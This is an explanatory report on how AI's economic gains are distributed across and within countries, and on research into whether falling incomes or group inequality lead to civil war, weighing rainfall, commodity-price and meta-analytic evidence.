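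All of this data comes from one company, Anthropic, which does not operate in China. The country scores leave out business customers who connect their own software to Claude, and a Nigerian who uses only ChatGPT or a free Chinese model is not counted. Claude has also long attracted more programmers than its rivals, which could exaggerate the lead of countries with many programmers. The data are even weaker evidence about incomes. In January 2026 a Financial Times headline reported Anthropic's warning that rich countries' greater use of AI could deepen inequality, but *What does Anthropic's Latest Economic Index Data Really tell us?* (2026) objected that the underlying research didn't really support the claim.

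In an IMF working paper, *Aggregate Gains from AI and Their Distribution*, Fan and Nguyen (2026) used the same logs to study who benefits within each country. Their index is zero when AI use is spread evenly across low- and high-paid occupations, and it approaches 1 when nearly all use is in the best-paid ones. The United States scores 0.49 and Tanzania 0.98. Professionals make up fewer than 5% of Tanzania's workers, so farmers, cleaners and shop staff there get almost nothing from AI directly. AI use may be becoming less concentrated. Between November 2025 and February 2026 the index fell in 53 of 110 countries, compared with 32 of 108 in the previous three months. It was more likely to fall in countries where English is an official language.

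Fan and Nguyen also value the time that AI saves at $2.7 trillion a year across 86 countries, or 3.4% of their combined GDP. Other assumptions about Claude's market share give a range of $1.6 trillion to $6.1 trillion. They price each hour at local wages, so an hour saved in Tanzania adds far less to the total than an hour saved in Texas, even if it matters as much to the person who saved it. Saved time is also not the same as output, and they cite surveys in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia in which most firms reported no measurable effect of AI on productivity or employment so far.

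### Computing power and cheap models

Compute, the specialised chips and data centres used to train and run AI, is far more concentrated than the use of AI. The United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's top 500 AI supercomputers and China has 15%, according to the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026). Companies in those two countries also develop almost all the leading general-purpose models.

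That leaves 10% for everyone else, including Japan, Britain and the European Union. The divide in compute is between two countries and the rest of the world, and one of the two, China, is a middle-income country. The panel adds that many advanced economies, like most other countries, lack the expertise to assess the most capable models. Owning the machines affects who earns the profits and who can cut off access. It has less effect on who can normally use AI, because someone in Nairobi can use a model running in a data centre in Virginia.

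Using AI has also become much cheaper. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* found that the price of using a model that could match GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, on a standard knowledge test fell from $20 per million tokens (word fragments) in November 2022 to $0.07 in October 2024. Open-weight models, whose files anyone can download and run, put further pressure on prices because any hosting company can offer the same model. The research group Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models trailed the most advanced models overall by about three months on average.

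This is strong evidence against the idea that poor countries will be stuck with obsolete AI. A hospital in Uganda that runs a free model three months behind the best has far better AI than any hospital had in 2023. But the price per token has fallen faster than the cost of a reliable internet connection or a trained nurse, and newer agents use many more tokens per job than a simple chat.

### Trials in poor countries

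Randomised trials can show whether AI helps people in poor countries once they have it. The most direct evidence on incomes comes from Kenya. In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024) studied 640 small-business owners. They gave a random group an adviser on WhatsApp that ran on GPT-4, and gave the others a standard business guide.

On average, the adviser had no detectable effect on revenue and profit. Owners whose businesses were already doing well gained about 15%, while those who had been struggling did about 8% worse. The two groups asked similar questions and received similar advice, but they differed in which suggestions they picked and how they carried them out. Generic advice to cut prices, for instance, could easily hurt a shop with thin margins. (GPT-4 dates from 2023, and a current model might notice the thin margins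 and ask about them.)

AI has produced better results in education. *From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues, 2025), a World Bank study, randomly assigned secondary-school students in Benin City, Nigeria, to a six-week after-school programme in which they practised English with a GPT-4-based chatbot under a teacher's guidance. Students who were offered a place scored 0.31 standard deviations higher on a final test of English, AI knowledge and digital skills, enough to move the median student to about the 62nd percentile. They also did better in their regular end-of-year exams.

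However, the comparison group got no extra lessons, so the trial cannot separate the effect of the chatbot from that of six weeks of additional teaching. An earlier trial in Ghana has a similar weakness. In *Effective and Scalable Math Support*, Henkel, Horne-Robinson and colleagues (2024) gave pupils two half-hour sessions a week with a WhatsApp maths tutor called Rori, on top of their normal lessons. After eight months, these pupils had gained 0.37 standard deviations more than pupils who didn't use Rori. The two trials found roughly the same result with different countries, subjects and tutors, so a fluke is less likely, but it is unclear how much of the gain came from the extra hour of maths.

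*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025) compared nearly 40,000 visits to 15 clinics in Nairobi. Clinicians with an AI system that checked their decisions made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than clinicians without it. Patients in the two groups did not differ significantly in how often they reported feeling better. OpenAI, whose model the system used, took part in the study.

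These results support the argument that AI is most valuable where experts are scarce. They also show that access to AI doesn't guarantee a benefit, since the Kenyan shopkeepers all had the same AI adviser and some lost money. None of the trials measures the gap between countries. To measure it, someone would have to compare the gain in Benin City with the gain the same chatbot brings students in Boston.

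### Outsourcing jobs

Figures up to 2025 show no collapse in the service-export industries of India and the Philippines, which should be among the first to suffer if AI were already destroying poor countries' service exports. The Philippine outsourcing industry employed about 1.8 million people at the end of 2024, up from a year earlier, according to its trade association. India's counterpart, Nasscom, reported 5.8 million technology workers in the year to March 2025, a net gain of about 126,000. Tata Consultancy Services, India's largest software exporter, announced in July 2025 that it would cut about 12,000 jobs, or 2% of its staff, though its chief executive blamed mismatched skills rather than AI.

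AI has also made some of these workers more productive. Fan and Nguyen cite a study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues of call-centre staff, most of them in the Philippines. An AI assistant raised the staff's productivity by 15% on average and helped the least experienced most.

Those headcounts predate the agents of 2026, which can complete many tasks that the assistants of 2024 could only speed up. Outsourcing contracts often last several years, so employment may respond late. For 2026, the national figures are only indirectly reassuring, because a country can grow quickly while its call centres shrink. The IMF forecasts 7.0% growth for India this year and next, and the IMF's head, Kristalina Georgieva, listed India among the technology leaders with substantial growth upgrades, according to Xinhua's *IMF, World Bank warn of mounting debt, divergent AI boom* (2026).

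In a survey of about 9,700 Claude users, Anthropic (2026) found that those in lower-income countries thought AI could already do more of their work, and worried more about job losses, than those in higher-income countries did. Regular Claude users are not typical workers, but their work is much closer than farming to the jobs that clients outsource.

Even large job losses would be small compared with the projected shortage of work. World Bank President Ajay Banga said at the same meetings that 1.2 billion young people in developing countries will reach working age over the next decade, while projections show only 420 million new jobs. India's technology workers and the Philippines' outsourcing staff together equal about 1% of that shortfall. Losing their jobs would hurt particular cities and reduce the supply of foreign currency.

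### What is measured and what is forecast

Claude use by country, the trial results and the hardware exporters' growth in early 2026 are direct measurements, although the Claude data cover only one company's customers. The shares of computing power are estimates. The IMF's growth figures for the whole of 2026 are forecasts that depend on when the Strait of Hormuz reopens. The largest part of the feared gap, in which AI makes rich economies permanently more productive than poor ones, is still entirely a forecast.

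## Do falling incomes cause civil war?

In the IMF's models, AI raises incomes in every region, but particular countries or areas could still become poorer, for instance if robots cut the price of the goods they export. Researchers have linked such losses to civil war more often than to any other large-scale harm. In theory, a fall in income could make civil war more or less likely, because it strengthens some reasons for fighting and weakens others.

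### Why theory gives no clear answer

When wages fall, armed groups find recruits more easily because people give up less income by joining. This is called the opportunity-cost effect. The rapacity effect works in the opposite direction. Rebels often fight for oilfields, mines or control of the treasury, and rebellion is less tempting when these are worth less. The state-capacity effect makes conflict more likely when incomes fall, because a government that loses revenue has less money for soldiers, for roads to move them on and for buying off its opponents.

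Suppose that a man earns 100 a year. If he rebels, he has a 0.3 chance of a prize worth 300, so he can expect 0.3 × 300 = 90, and he stays at work. If only his wage falls by 20%, to 80, he joins the rebels. If the prize also falls by 20%, to 240, rebellion offers him 72 and he stays at work after all. But the government may have lost revenue too. If its weaker army raises the rebels' chance of winning to 0.35, rebellion is worth 84 and he joins. The tipping point is a chance of one third, so a small change in the army's strength can decide the matter. (The example ignores the risk of being killed, as well as loyalty and coercion, which matter a great deal to real recruits.)

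The risk of war depends on whose income falls and for how long. A collapse in coffee prices mostly reduces wages, whereas a collapse in oil prices mostly reduces government revenue and the value of ruling the country. A drought cuts a farmer's earnings this year but hardly changes the value of ruling the country for the next decade, so he has an unusually good reason to fight now. A permanent decline reduces both, so he has less reason to leave work and fight. If AI permanently destroys an export industry, evidence from droughts may therefore lead us to overestimate the danger.

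### Rainfall and conflict in Africa

Miguel, Satyanath and Sergenti (2004), in *Economic Shocks and Civil Conflict*, used rainfall as a natural experiment. In the median African country only 1% of cropland is irrigated, so a dry year reduces national income. For 41 African countries from 1981 to 1999, they estimated how much of each country's economic growth came from changes in rainfall that year and the year before, then checked whether conflict was more common when this rain-driven growth was low. A 10% increase in rainfall from one year to the next raised economic growth in the second year by about half a percentage point.

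Miguel and colleagues found that a fall of five percentage points in an African country's economic growth raised the chance of civil conflict the following year by more than 12 points. Since conflict was under way in 27% of all country-years, this was an increase of nearly half. For wars with at least 1,000 battle deaths a year, the same fall raised the chance by about 7 points from an average of 17%, though the statistical evidence was weaker. The effect was no smaller in richer or more democratic countries, which surprised the researchers.

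The estimate is imprecise, with a standard error that implies a 95% range of roughly 2 to 24 points. Even that range is probably too narrow, because rainfall predicted growth only weakly. The F-statistic, the usual measure of how strong such a prediction is, was 4.5, and economists generally want at least 10.

Ciccone (2011), in a comment also titled *Economic Shocks and Civil Conflict*, raised a more basic objection. Rainfall tends to return to normal after an unusual year. If a country gets 1,000 millimetres of rain, then 1,300, then 1,000 again, its rainfall in the third year is perfectly ordinary, but the year-on-year change is a drop of 23%. Anyone who measures drought by the change will record one. Ciccone showed how this can mislead. If rainfall is independent from year to year, a regression on changes gives the following coefficient for last year's change:

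b = (α₀ + α₁ − 2α₂) ÷ 3

Here α₀, α₁ and α₂ are the true effects on conflict of rainfall this year, last year and two years ago. Suppose only rainfall two years ago matters and more of it increases conflict, so α₂ is 0.3 and the other two are zero. Then b is −0.2, and a researcher would wrongly conclude that falling rainfall causes conflict. When Ciccone used the level of rainfall instead of the change, conflict in the original data was no more likely after a dry year, but it was more likely two years after a wet one, which is hard to explain. In newer data through 2009, he found no robust link between rainfall and conflict.

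In *Re-examining Economic Shocks and Civil Conflict*, Miguel and Satyanath (2011) replied that their question was about the effect of income, and that Ciccone had tested only the effect of weather. When they repeated their two-step method with rainfall levels, a five-point fall in growth raised the chance of conflict by 9.5 points, just short of the usual standard of statistical significance. They also defended using changes in rainfall, because behavioural economists have found that people react strongly to losses relative to what they are used to. Rainfall no longer predicted African growth after 1999, perhaps because economies had become less dependent on farming, so the lack of a link between rain and conflict in those years is weak evidence about the effect of income.

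Both sides have a point, and the data cannot settle the dispute. In the rainfall-level regression, the coefficients for rainfall one and two years earlier were −0.115 and +0.110. They should be nearly equal and opposite like this if the change in rainfall is what matters, but neither was statistically distinguishable from zero. Miguel and Satyanath also mention that two versions of the same conflict database, covering the same countries, had a correlation of only 0.85. The 2004 study made it more plausible that lost income causes conflict, but its estimate of 12 points is too fragile to apply to AI.

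### Export prices and the start of wars

World commodity prices offer a different test, closer to what AI might do, since price changes tend to last much longer than droughts. Bazzi and Blattman (2014), in *Economic Shocks and Conflict*, tracked the prices of 65 commodities exported by developing countries from 1957 to 2007. They gave each country a price index based on its exports, and multiplied changes in the index by the size of its commodity exports relative to GDP. A fall in the price of copper therefore counted for far more in Zambia than in India.

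Bazzi and Blattman also separated exports by type. Annual crops employ many people and bring in little tax, so changes in their prices mainly test the opportunity-cost effect. Oil and metals employ few people but bring in a lot of revenue, so changes in their prices test the rapacity and state-capacity effects. Neither kind of price had a detectable effect on whether new conflicts broke out, even when the shock was large and the country was already at high risk. In a 2011 version of the paper, Bazzi and Blattman argued that errors and publication bias, journals' preference for striking results, had probably distorted the whole field.

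Ciccone (2025), in *Agricultural Prices and the Onset of Civil War*, reanalysed Bazzi and Blattman's data on 118 countries and traced their null result to the weights in the price index. They had updated each country's weights over time, using its exports two to four years earlier. But political trouble can disrupt farming years before a war breaks out. If coffee growers abandon their land, coffee's weight shrinks, and the index changes even though no world price has moved. Ciccone kept the weights fixed so that only prices could change the index.

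With fixed weights, a typical three-year rise in farm prices (about 20%) reduced the chance of a civil war starting in a given year by 0.5 to 0.6 percentage points, or roughly 30% of the usual risk. In sub-Saharan Africa the reduction was about half of the usual risk, and since 1980 about 60%. With Bazzi and Blattman's changing weights, the estimated effects were less than half as large and not statistically significant.

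This is the best recent evidence that economic losses help to start full-scale wars, but it is not decisive. Bazzi reported in slides from a 2014 lecture, *Commodity Price Shocks and Conflict*, that he and Blattman had tried fixed weights from 1980 and that these did not drive their results. Bazzi and Blattman also usually scaled price changes by the share of exports in GDP and looked at several definitions of conflict, while Ciccone used unscaled price changes and only the threshold of 1,000 deaths. The different results may come from a combination of such choices. Many of Ciccone's results are only marginally significant, and the effect over the full global sample was not significant when he used just the price of each country's main farm export.

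Even if Ciccone is right, the number of extra wars would be small. Suppose a price collapse of typical size hits 50 developing countries at once and raises each country's annual risk of civil war by 0.55 percentage points for three years. This assumes that price falls affect risk as much as price rises do. The expected number of additional civil wars is 50 × 0.0055 × 3, or about 0.8. One extra civil war could be a disaster for tens of millions of people, but it is a modest input to an estimate of global catastrophic risk, and AI would have to do a great deal of economic damage to produce it.

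### Coffee, oil and food

National averages can hide opposite effects in different places. Colombia is a useful test because one civil war affected regions that depended on very different products. Dube and Vargas (2013), in *Commodity Price Shocks and Civil Conflict*, compared municipalities that grew a lot of coffee with those that grew little, before and after coffee prices fell sharply in the 1990s. They counted guerrilla attacks, paramilitary attacks, clashes and casualties. Colombia produces enough coffee to influence the price, so they used other coffee countries' exports to isolate price changes that originated outside Colombia.

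Dube and Vargas found that the fall in coffee prices reduced wages and increased violence more in coffee-growing municipalities than elsewhere, as the opportunity-cost effect predicts. In the oil region, violence increased when oil prices rose, because higher prices increased local government budgets and gave armed groups more to steal or extort. The same contrast appeared in six other farming and natural-resource industries. All these places had the same national government and were in the same war, so differences between countries cannot explain the contrast.

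Food prices have a more complicated effect because an increase raises the incomes of people who sell food but lowers the real incomes of people who buy it. *The Economic Origins of Conflict in Africa* (McGuirk and Burke, 2020) compares grid cells across the continent that grew food with those that did not. It distinguishes "factor conflict", in which armed groups fight to control territory, from "output conflict", in which people seize food or other goods. In cells that grew food, higher food prices reduced factor conflict, because farming had become more rewarding, but increased output conflict. In cells that grew none, both kinds of conflict increased because real wages had fallen.

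A typical rise in prices reduced conflict over territory in the growing areas by about 15%, according to the 2017 version of McGuirk and Burke's paper. *Food fights*, their summary of an earlier version for the International Growth Centre, gave a 17% reduction there and a 9% increase in other populated areas. A country's average income could therefore stay the same while conflict moved from the countryside to the towns.

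### What 46 natural experiments add up to

Blair, Christensen and Rudkin (2020) combined this research in a meta-analysis, *Do Commodity Price Shocks Cause Armed Conflict?*, published in a journal in 2021. They started with 3,346 papers and kept 46 that used world prices as a natural experiment. They could put the results of 37 of these on a common scale, the change in conflict for a typical change in price, both in standard deviations. A positive number means that higher prices increase conflict.

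| Commodity | Fixed-effects average | Random-effects average | Number of estimates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Farm goods | −0.021 | −0.009 (not significant) | 45 |
| Oil and gas | +0.010 | +0.010 | 13 |
| Small-scale (artisanal) mining | +0.004 | +0.004 (borderline) | 16 |
| Commercial mining | 0.000 (not significant) | +0.003 (not significant) | 4 |
| All types, equally weighted | −0.001 (not significant) | +0.004 (not significant) | 88 |

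Commodity prices have no overall effect on conflict because the effects of farm and oil prices cancel out. This fits the results from Colombia. Small-scale mining employs many people, so higher prices should keep them out of armed groups. But rebels can easily carry off diamonds and gold, and this seems to matter slightly more.

The fixed-effects average summarizes the existing studies, giving much more weight to the precise ones. The random-effects average allows the true effect to vary from place to place, which makes it the better guide to a case that nobody has studied, such as AI. For farm goods, the random-effects average is less than half the fixed-effects one and could be due to chance (p = 0.165). The effect also differs between crops. Blair and colleagues cite Crost and Felter's finding from the Philippines that higher banana prices worsened conflict only where large plantations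 grew the fruit.

Blair and colleagues applied their averages to real price movements. The near-tripling of coffee prices between 1993 and 1998 would have reduced attacks in coffee areas by about 55% of the usual level using the fixed-effects average, or about 24% using the random-effects average. The doubling of oil prices between 1998 and 2000 would have increased paramilitary attacks in Colombia's oil areas by about 16%. These effects on local violence are large, but few countries' total incomes could change as much as these prices did.

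### Starting a war and prolonging one

A shock too small to start a war might still prolong one, since a group that already has weapons and commanders needs only more recruits or a weaker opponent. Bazzi and Blattman tested new and existing conflicts separately, and found that rising export prices had no effect on new conflicts but weakly shortened existing wars and made them less deadly. Their favoured explanations were that governments had more money to fight rebels and individuals had less reason to keep fighting. If falling prices have the opposite effect, countries already at war would suffer most from an AI shock.

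Other evidence is mixed. Bazzi's lecture also covered work by Berman and Couttenier on small grid cells in sub-Saharan Africa from 1980 to 2006. When foreign demand for local products rose, conflict fell most in cells close to ports, which were more open to trade, but the effect was weaker for whole countries. Bazzi concluded that outside income shocks affect where and how intensely an existing war is fought, but not necessarily whether one starts. However, the meta-analysis found no significant difference between studies of the outbreak, presence and intensity of conflict, though it combined rather few studies of each kind and could easily have missed a difference.

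Miguel and colleagues' rainfall results do not settle whether falling incomes cause civil war. Their main measure counts every year in which a conflict is under way, so it mixes new conflicts with continuing ones. They also say their method is better suited to studying what triggers conflicts than how long they last.

### A trial with former fighters

Studies of prices and rainfall can only infer what potential recruits are thinking. *Can Employment Reduce Lawlessness and Rebellion?* (Blattman and Annan, 2016) reports a randomised trial with more than 1,000 high-risk men in Liberia, many of them former fighters who were mining illegally or occupying rubber plantations. The trial offered a randomly chosen group farm training, counselling, and tools and supplies to start farming. Fourteen months after the programme ended, men who had accepted the offer farmed more, earned more from it and spent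 about a fifth less time on illicit work.

While the trial was running, war broke out in neighbouring Côte d'Ivoire and recruiters came looking for mercenaries. Men in the programme showed less interest in going, especially those who had not yet received their supplies and were expecting a cash payment later. They stood to lose that payment if they left, which suggests that expected income matters as well as current wages. A young man who believes that AI will soon make his trade worthless might therefore become easier to recruit before he loses any income, though nobody has tested this.

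The trial gives unusually direct support to the opportunity-cost effect. However, it shows that better work made men less willing to fight for pay, not that worse work drives settled people into rebellion. Unlike most people who lose a job, these men had fought before and knew commanders personally.

### The pandemic recession

In 2020 the world economy shrank by about 3% and most poor countries lost income, but the number of conflicts changed little. The Uppsala Conflict Data Program counted 54 conflicts involving a government in 2019, 56 in 2020 and 54 in 2021. If income losses reliably started wars, new ones should have broken out in many places. The largest new war, in Ethiopia's Tigray region, began in November 2020 after a struggle over federal power and a postponed election, while Ethiopia's economy was still growing.

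This is weak evidence against the worry, because nearly every country suffered at once, leaving no unaffected group for comparison. Lockdowns may also have made it harder to organise a rebellion, and emergency lending kept some governments solvent. The count rose to 61 in 2024. That was too late to fit the pattern in the rainfall study, where conflict followed lower growth within a year, but debts from the pandemic could have contributed. The recession does at least show that incomes can fall suddenly in many countries without setting off a wave of civil wars.

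### Which of these shocks would AI resemble?

If robots made clothes and electronics cheaper, the wages of people who make them by hand would fall. The closest parallel is the fall in coffee prices, and the evidence from farm goods suggests that violence would increase in the affected areas. But factory workers, unlike coffee growers, mostly live in or near cities, where the army is close by, and in Bangladesh, for example, most garment workers are women, whom armed groups seldom recruit.

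Mexican maize may be a closer match than coffee, because its decline was lasting and came from competition abroad. Bazzi's lecture describes a study by Dube, García-Ponce and Thom of the years after Mexico opened its market to American grain. Maize prices fell by 59% between 1990 and 2005. In areas suited to maize, rural wages fell, farmers grew more marijuana and opium poppies, and drug cartels expanded and killed more people. Mexico had no civil war in the ordinary sense, which suggests that people who lose a livelihood may turn to organised crime instead of rebellion. Studies that count only battles with the government would miss much of this harm.

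Higher demand for minerals would affect conflict more like a rise in the price of oil. Data centres need copper, and electronic components contain tantalum, much of which comes from small mines in eastern Congo. An AI boom that raised these prices would make the producing countries richer but could still increase violence. In a study of about 700 African mines cited in Bazzi's lecture, Berman and colleagues found that price rises explained 13% to 21% of average violence across the region from 1997 to 2010. The meta-analysis found no average effect for commercial mines, but it had only four estimates.

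The danger also depends on whether rebels can reach the resource. Ciccone cites a study of 132 countries from 1962 to 2009, in which Andersen and colleagues found that higher oil prices escalated conflict in countries with large onshore fields and reduced it in countries whose oil was offshore. Rebels can attack a pipeline on land far more easily than a platform at sea, so offshore revenue mostly strengthens the government. By the same reasoning, a country that earns money from AI through a few guarded data centres should be in less danger than one that earns it from thousands of small mines.

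Lost service jobs, the most immediate threat from today's AI, do not closely resemble any of the shocks in these studies. A call-centre agent or bookkeeper is urban, fairly well educated and better paid than most of the population. In the earlier example, someone who earns 400 and has to fall back on casual work at 120 loses 70% of his income but still has no financial reason to join a rebellion worth 90. The people he used to pay, such as drivers, cleaners and food sellers, have lower wages and may be closer to the point where fighting pays better than work.

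McGuirk and Burke's results for areas without farms give some idea of what might follow. Real wages fell there too when food prices rose, while farmers elsewhere did well, and violence increased, including the seizure of goods. But higher food prices hurt everyone in a town, including the poorest, whereas AI would first affect a minority with savings and qualifications, so protests, crime and emigration seem likelier responses than insurgency. The state-capacity effect could matter more than the lost wages if the industry had supplied much of the country's tax revenue and foreign currency.

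### Growing more slowly than others

Most of these studies examine a place's own gains and losses, so they provide little evidence about the effects of falling behind other places. In the worked example, the man compares his wage with what he could gain from rebelling, and the average income in California doesn't affect that comparison. If AI makes Americans 5% richer and him 3% richer, his incentive to rebel stays the same or weakens slightly, unless the prize or the rebels' chance of winning also increases.

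The statistics blur this distinction somewhat. The price studies usually remove whatever affects all countries in a given year, so a country whose export prices rise by 5% while everyone else's rise by 15% looks the same as one whose prices fall by 5% while everyone else's rise by 5%. The studies assume, without testing it, that these two cases are equally dangerous. Miguel and colleagues similarly treat a slowdown from 6% growth to 1% like a change from 1% growth to a 4% contraction. They found no significant difference between the effects of good and bad shocks, so a sharp slowdown might carry some risk even if incomes don't fall. But they measure a slowdown against the country's own past growth, and a country can fall behind the United States without slowing at all.

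Blair and colleagues also note that the studies in their meta-analysis measure nearly immediate effects, so they cannot detect processes that take decades. Slow divergence might still weaken a state or leave lasting grievances between groups. But in the IMF's simulations, AI leaves poor countries richer than they would be without it. If that happens and the gains reach ordinary workers and the treasury, the opportunity-cost and state-capacity effects both imply slightly fewer civil wars.

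## Does inequality cause rebellion or terrorism?

Rebels may care about more than their wages and the spoils of fighting. In his 1970 book *Why Men Rebel*, the political scientist Ted Robert Gurr popularized the theory that people rebel because of relative deprivation, which he defined as the gap they perceive between the living conditions to which they feel entitled and those they think they can get and keep. He repeated this definition in *Why Men Rebel Redux* (Gurr, 2011).

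This gap can widen even when incomes rise. Someone who earns 100 and feels entitled to 110 is 10 short. If his pay rises to 105 but he comes to feel entitled to 130 because of what he sees online, he is 25 short. The theory could therefore apply to countries that grow but fall behind, if people there base their expectations on what happens abroad.

In Gurr's model, discontent is only the first of three conditions for rebellion. People must also believe political action is justified and useful, and they must be organised well enough to withstand a government that tries to repress them or channel their anger elsewhere. Critics such as the sociologist Charles Tilly thought organisation mattered far more than discontent. Gurr later agreed that organisation is the immediate source of political action, but still held that grievances shape how people organise.

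### Rich and poor individuals

Most tests of the theory have used the Gini coefficient, a measure of income inequality that runs from 0, when everyone has the same income, to 1, when one person has all of it. Collier and Hoeffler (2004), in *Greed and grievance in civil war*, studied 161 countries from 1960 to 1999 and compared five-year periods of peace with those in which a civil war began. The average Gini was 0.410 before wars and 0.406 in peaceful periods. Land ownership was, if anything, slightly more equal before wars. Neither kind of inequality came close to statistical significance when Collier and Hoeffler adjusted for ethnic divisions, democracy, population and terrain. Average income differed much more, at $1,645 a head before wars and $4,219 in peaceful periods.

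Fearon and Laitin (2003) found much the same in data on civil wars since 1945. Gini coefficients did not help predict where wars would start, whereas a country with $1,000 less income per head had 45% higher odds of a new war each year. Fearon and Laitin explain this by arguing that many rebel forces can manage without broad popular anger, because they have only a few hundred or a few thousand active fighters, who survive by hiding from a weak state. They also argue that resentment is too common to explain why war breaks out in only a few countries and years.

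Both studies had poor data on inequality. Fearon and Laitin had figures for only 108 countries and filled the many gaps by interpolation. They concluded only that there was no *powerful* relationship across countries. Collier and Hoeffler's test of income inequality included just 41 wars. Both studies could have missed a modest effect.

The Gini coefficient may also be the wrong measure, because it doesn't show whether income differs between ethnic groups. Two countries, each with two ethnic groups of equal size, could both have a Gini of 0.25. In the first, half of each group earns 50 and the other half earns 150. In the second, everyone in one group earns 50 and everyone in the other earns 150. Only in the second can a rebel leader tell everyone in the poorer group that the richer group is living at their expense.

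### Rich and poor groups

Researchers call the second country's problem horizontal inequality, meaning inequality between ethnic, religious or regional groups. It is hard to measure because few governments publish incomes by ethnic group. In *Horizontal Inequalities and Ethnonationalist Civil War* (2011), Cederman, Weidmann and Gleditsch estimated it by combining two maps. One showed the world's economic output in 1990, in cells one degree of latitude and longitude across, and the other showed where each politically relevant ethnic group lived. They added up the output inside each group's territory and divided it by the group's population. Where a cell crossed a boundary, they split its output in proportion to the population on each side. By this measure, Slovenes and Croats in Yugoslavia were well above the national average, and Kosovo's Albanians were far below it.

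They then calculated how far each group was from the average:

inequality = [ln(g ÷ G)]²

Here g is the group's output per head and G is the country's average. The result is zero for a group at the average, and the same for a group with half the average as for one with double. Finally, they checked which groups had rebels who fought in their name and recruited from them.

Groups far from the national average were more likely to enter a civil conflict, even after adjusting for national income and whether the group had a share of executive power. The table converts the estimates into odds of a new conflict, relative to a group at the average. It covers only groups of at least 500,000 people because the method is unreliable for smaller ones.

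| Group's output per head | Odds, 1991–2005 | Odds, 1946–2005 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Half or double the average | 2.3 times as high | 1.4 times as high |
| One third or triple the average | 8.1 times as high | 2.2 times as high |

Cederman and colleagues looked separately at groups poorer and richer than their country's average, and found that both fought more than groups near the average. Poor groups may feel the state neglects them, while rich groups may feel they are subsidising everyone else, as in Slovenia and Croatia, which broke away from Yugoslavia.

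The size of the effect is very uncertain. The estimates for 1991 to 2005 rest on only 42 outbreaks of conflict, and adding the earlier decades makes the effect much smaller. Leaving out groups already fighting in 1990, which war may have made poor, hardly changed the result. In countries with bad statistics, such as Myanmar, the output map greatly understates inequality, which probably makes the estimated effect too small. The link holds for wars over territory, including separatist wars, but is unclear for wars over control of the central government.

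*Square Pegs in Round Holes* (Buhaug, Cederman and Gleditsch, 2014) tested whether the pattern holds for whole countries, using 183 outbreaks of conflict between 1960 and 2005. The authors divided each country's average income by that of its poorest ethnic group. The odds of a new conflict were about 38% higher when this ratio was higher by 1, for example when the poorest group earned half the average instead of all of it. Having an unusually rich group made no detectable difference, contrary to the 2011 study. Excluding the most unequal cases, Argentina, Russia and Thailand, considerably reduced the estimate for poor groups but strengthened the link with separatist wars.

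The Gini coefficient again had no effect on civil conflict overall. It did predict non-ethnic conflicts, most of which were attempts to take over the government, so inequality between individuals may matter for revolutions. The link to non-ethnic conflicts disappeared when Buhaug and colleagues switched to Fearon and Laitin's list of larger wars.

They also used data up to 1999 to predict which of 130 countries would have a new conflict in the following decade. A model with the usual measures of ethnic diversity and income inequality identified 4 of the 26 countries that did. A model with measures of group inequality and political discrimination identified 8, with slightly fewer false alarms. The better model still missed 18 countries, and some of its advantage came from the discrimination data. Countries that discriminated against a large ethnic group had more ethnic wars over control of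 the government, whatever the group's income.

This research found that unequal groups fight more than equal ones, which undermines the claim that grievances are too widespread to explain conflict. It does not show that these groups fight out of resentment. Neither study measured what people felt, and a poor region on the edge of a country may also be hard for the army to reach, which could itself explain the fighting.

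### Unequal gains from AI inside a poor country

AI could produce this kind of inequality even if every group in a country gets richer. Suppose a country has a majority of 9 million people with an average income of $2,000 and a minority of 1 million with an average income of $1,000. If AI raises the majority's income by 20% and the minority's by 5%, the minority's average income drops from 53% to 46% of the national average.

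In Cederman and colleagues' model for 1991 to 2005, that change raises the odds of the minority entering a conflict by about 36%. But the same model associates higher national income with less conflict, and the country is now 19% richer, which cancels about half of the increase. The net rise is 17%, or 3% using the estimates for the whole period since 1946. New conflicts began in about 1.1% of cases a year in the main sample, so even a 17% rise in the odds adds only about 0.2 percentage points to the annual risk. If gains were closer to the IMF's projections, such as 3% for the majority and nothing for the minority, the odds would rise by about 4%.

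This calculation treats correlations as causes. It also assumes that a group that falls behind within a few years behaves like one that has been behind for generations. Cederman and colleagues could not test the second assumption because they had output data for only one year.

The gains from AI might not follow ethnic lines. In Tanzania, where Fan and Nguyen found AI use almost entirely in the best-paid occupations, the immediate divide is between professionals and everyone else. Cederman, Gleditsch and Buhaug (2013), in *Inequality, Grievances, and Civil War*, argue that the connection between inequality and group identity is fundamental to mobilising people for violence. By this argument, a boom among accountants in an ethnically mixed capital would be less dangerous than one that enriched one ethnic group's home region.

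Language could turn an occupational divide into an ethnic one. If AI works well in the national language and badly in a minority's, the minority will get less from it even in the same jobs. Poor access to electricity and the internet could have a similar effect where minorities live in remote areas. But Buhaug and colleagues expect a poor group to rebel only if its members think the inequality is unjust and hold the country's rulers responsible. A minority could blame the government for its decisions about which provinces get power lines and whose language the schools teach, but could hardly blame it for the languages a foreign company chose for its chatbot.

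A region that prospers from AI could also become a source of conflict. If most of a country's data centres or electronics factories are in one province, and their taxes support the rest of the country, local politicians may argue that the province would be better off independent. The 2011 study gives some support to this concern, but the 2014 study does not.

### Do people compare themselves with foreigners?

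Inequality within a country can grow without any change in the gap between countries, so none of this evidence shows that a wider international gap is dangerous in itself. For that gap to cause violence through relative deprivation, people would have to compare themselves with foreigners, feel entitled to something closer to what foreigners have, and find someone to fight over it.

People often compare themselves with others in similar circumstances. Walker and Smith note in *Fifty Years of Relative Deprivation Research* that most working women compare their situation with that of other working women, not that of their male colleagues. If people overlook a better-paid man in the same office, a farmer in Malawi may not think much about a programmer in California. But this is an analogy, not direct evidence of how people in poor countries view foreigners. Even if a survey asked them about foreigners,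 researchers would still have to link the answers to violence.

Consistent with this, Gurr notes that recent protesters against globalisation were mainly young people in rich countries who benefited from it. He asks, but does not answer, why the poor of the global South were not protesting instead. They may have cared just as much but lacked the time, money or freedom to protest. They may also have protested about food prices or corruption at home, and outsiders would not have recognised those protests as a response to globalisation.

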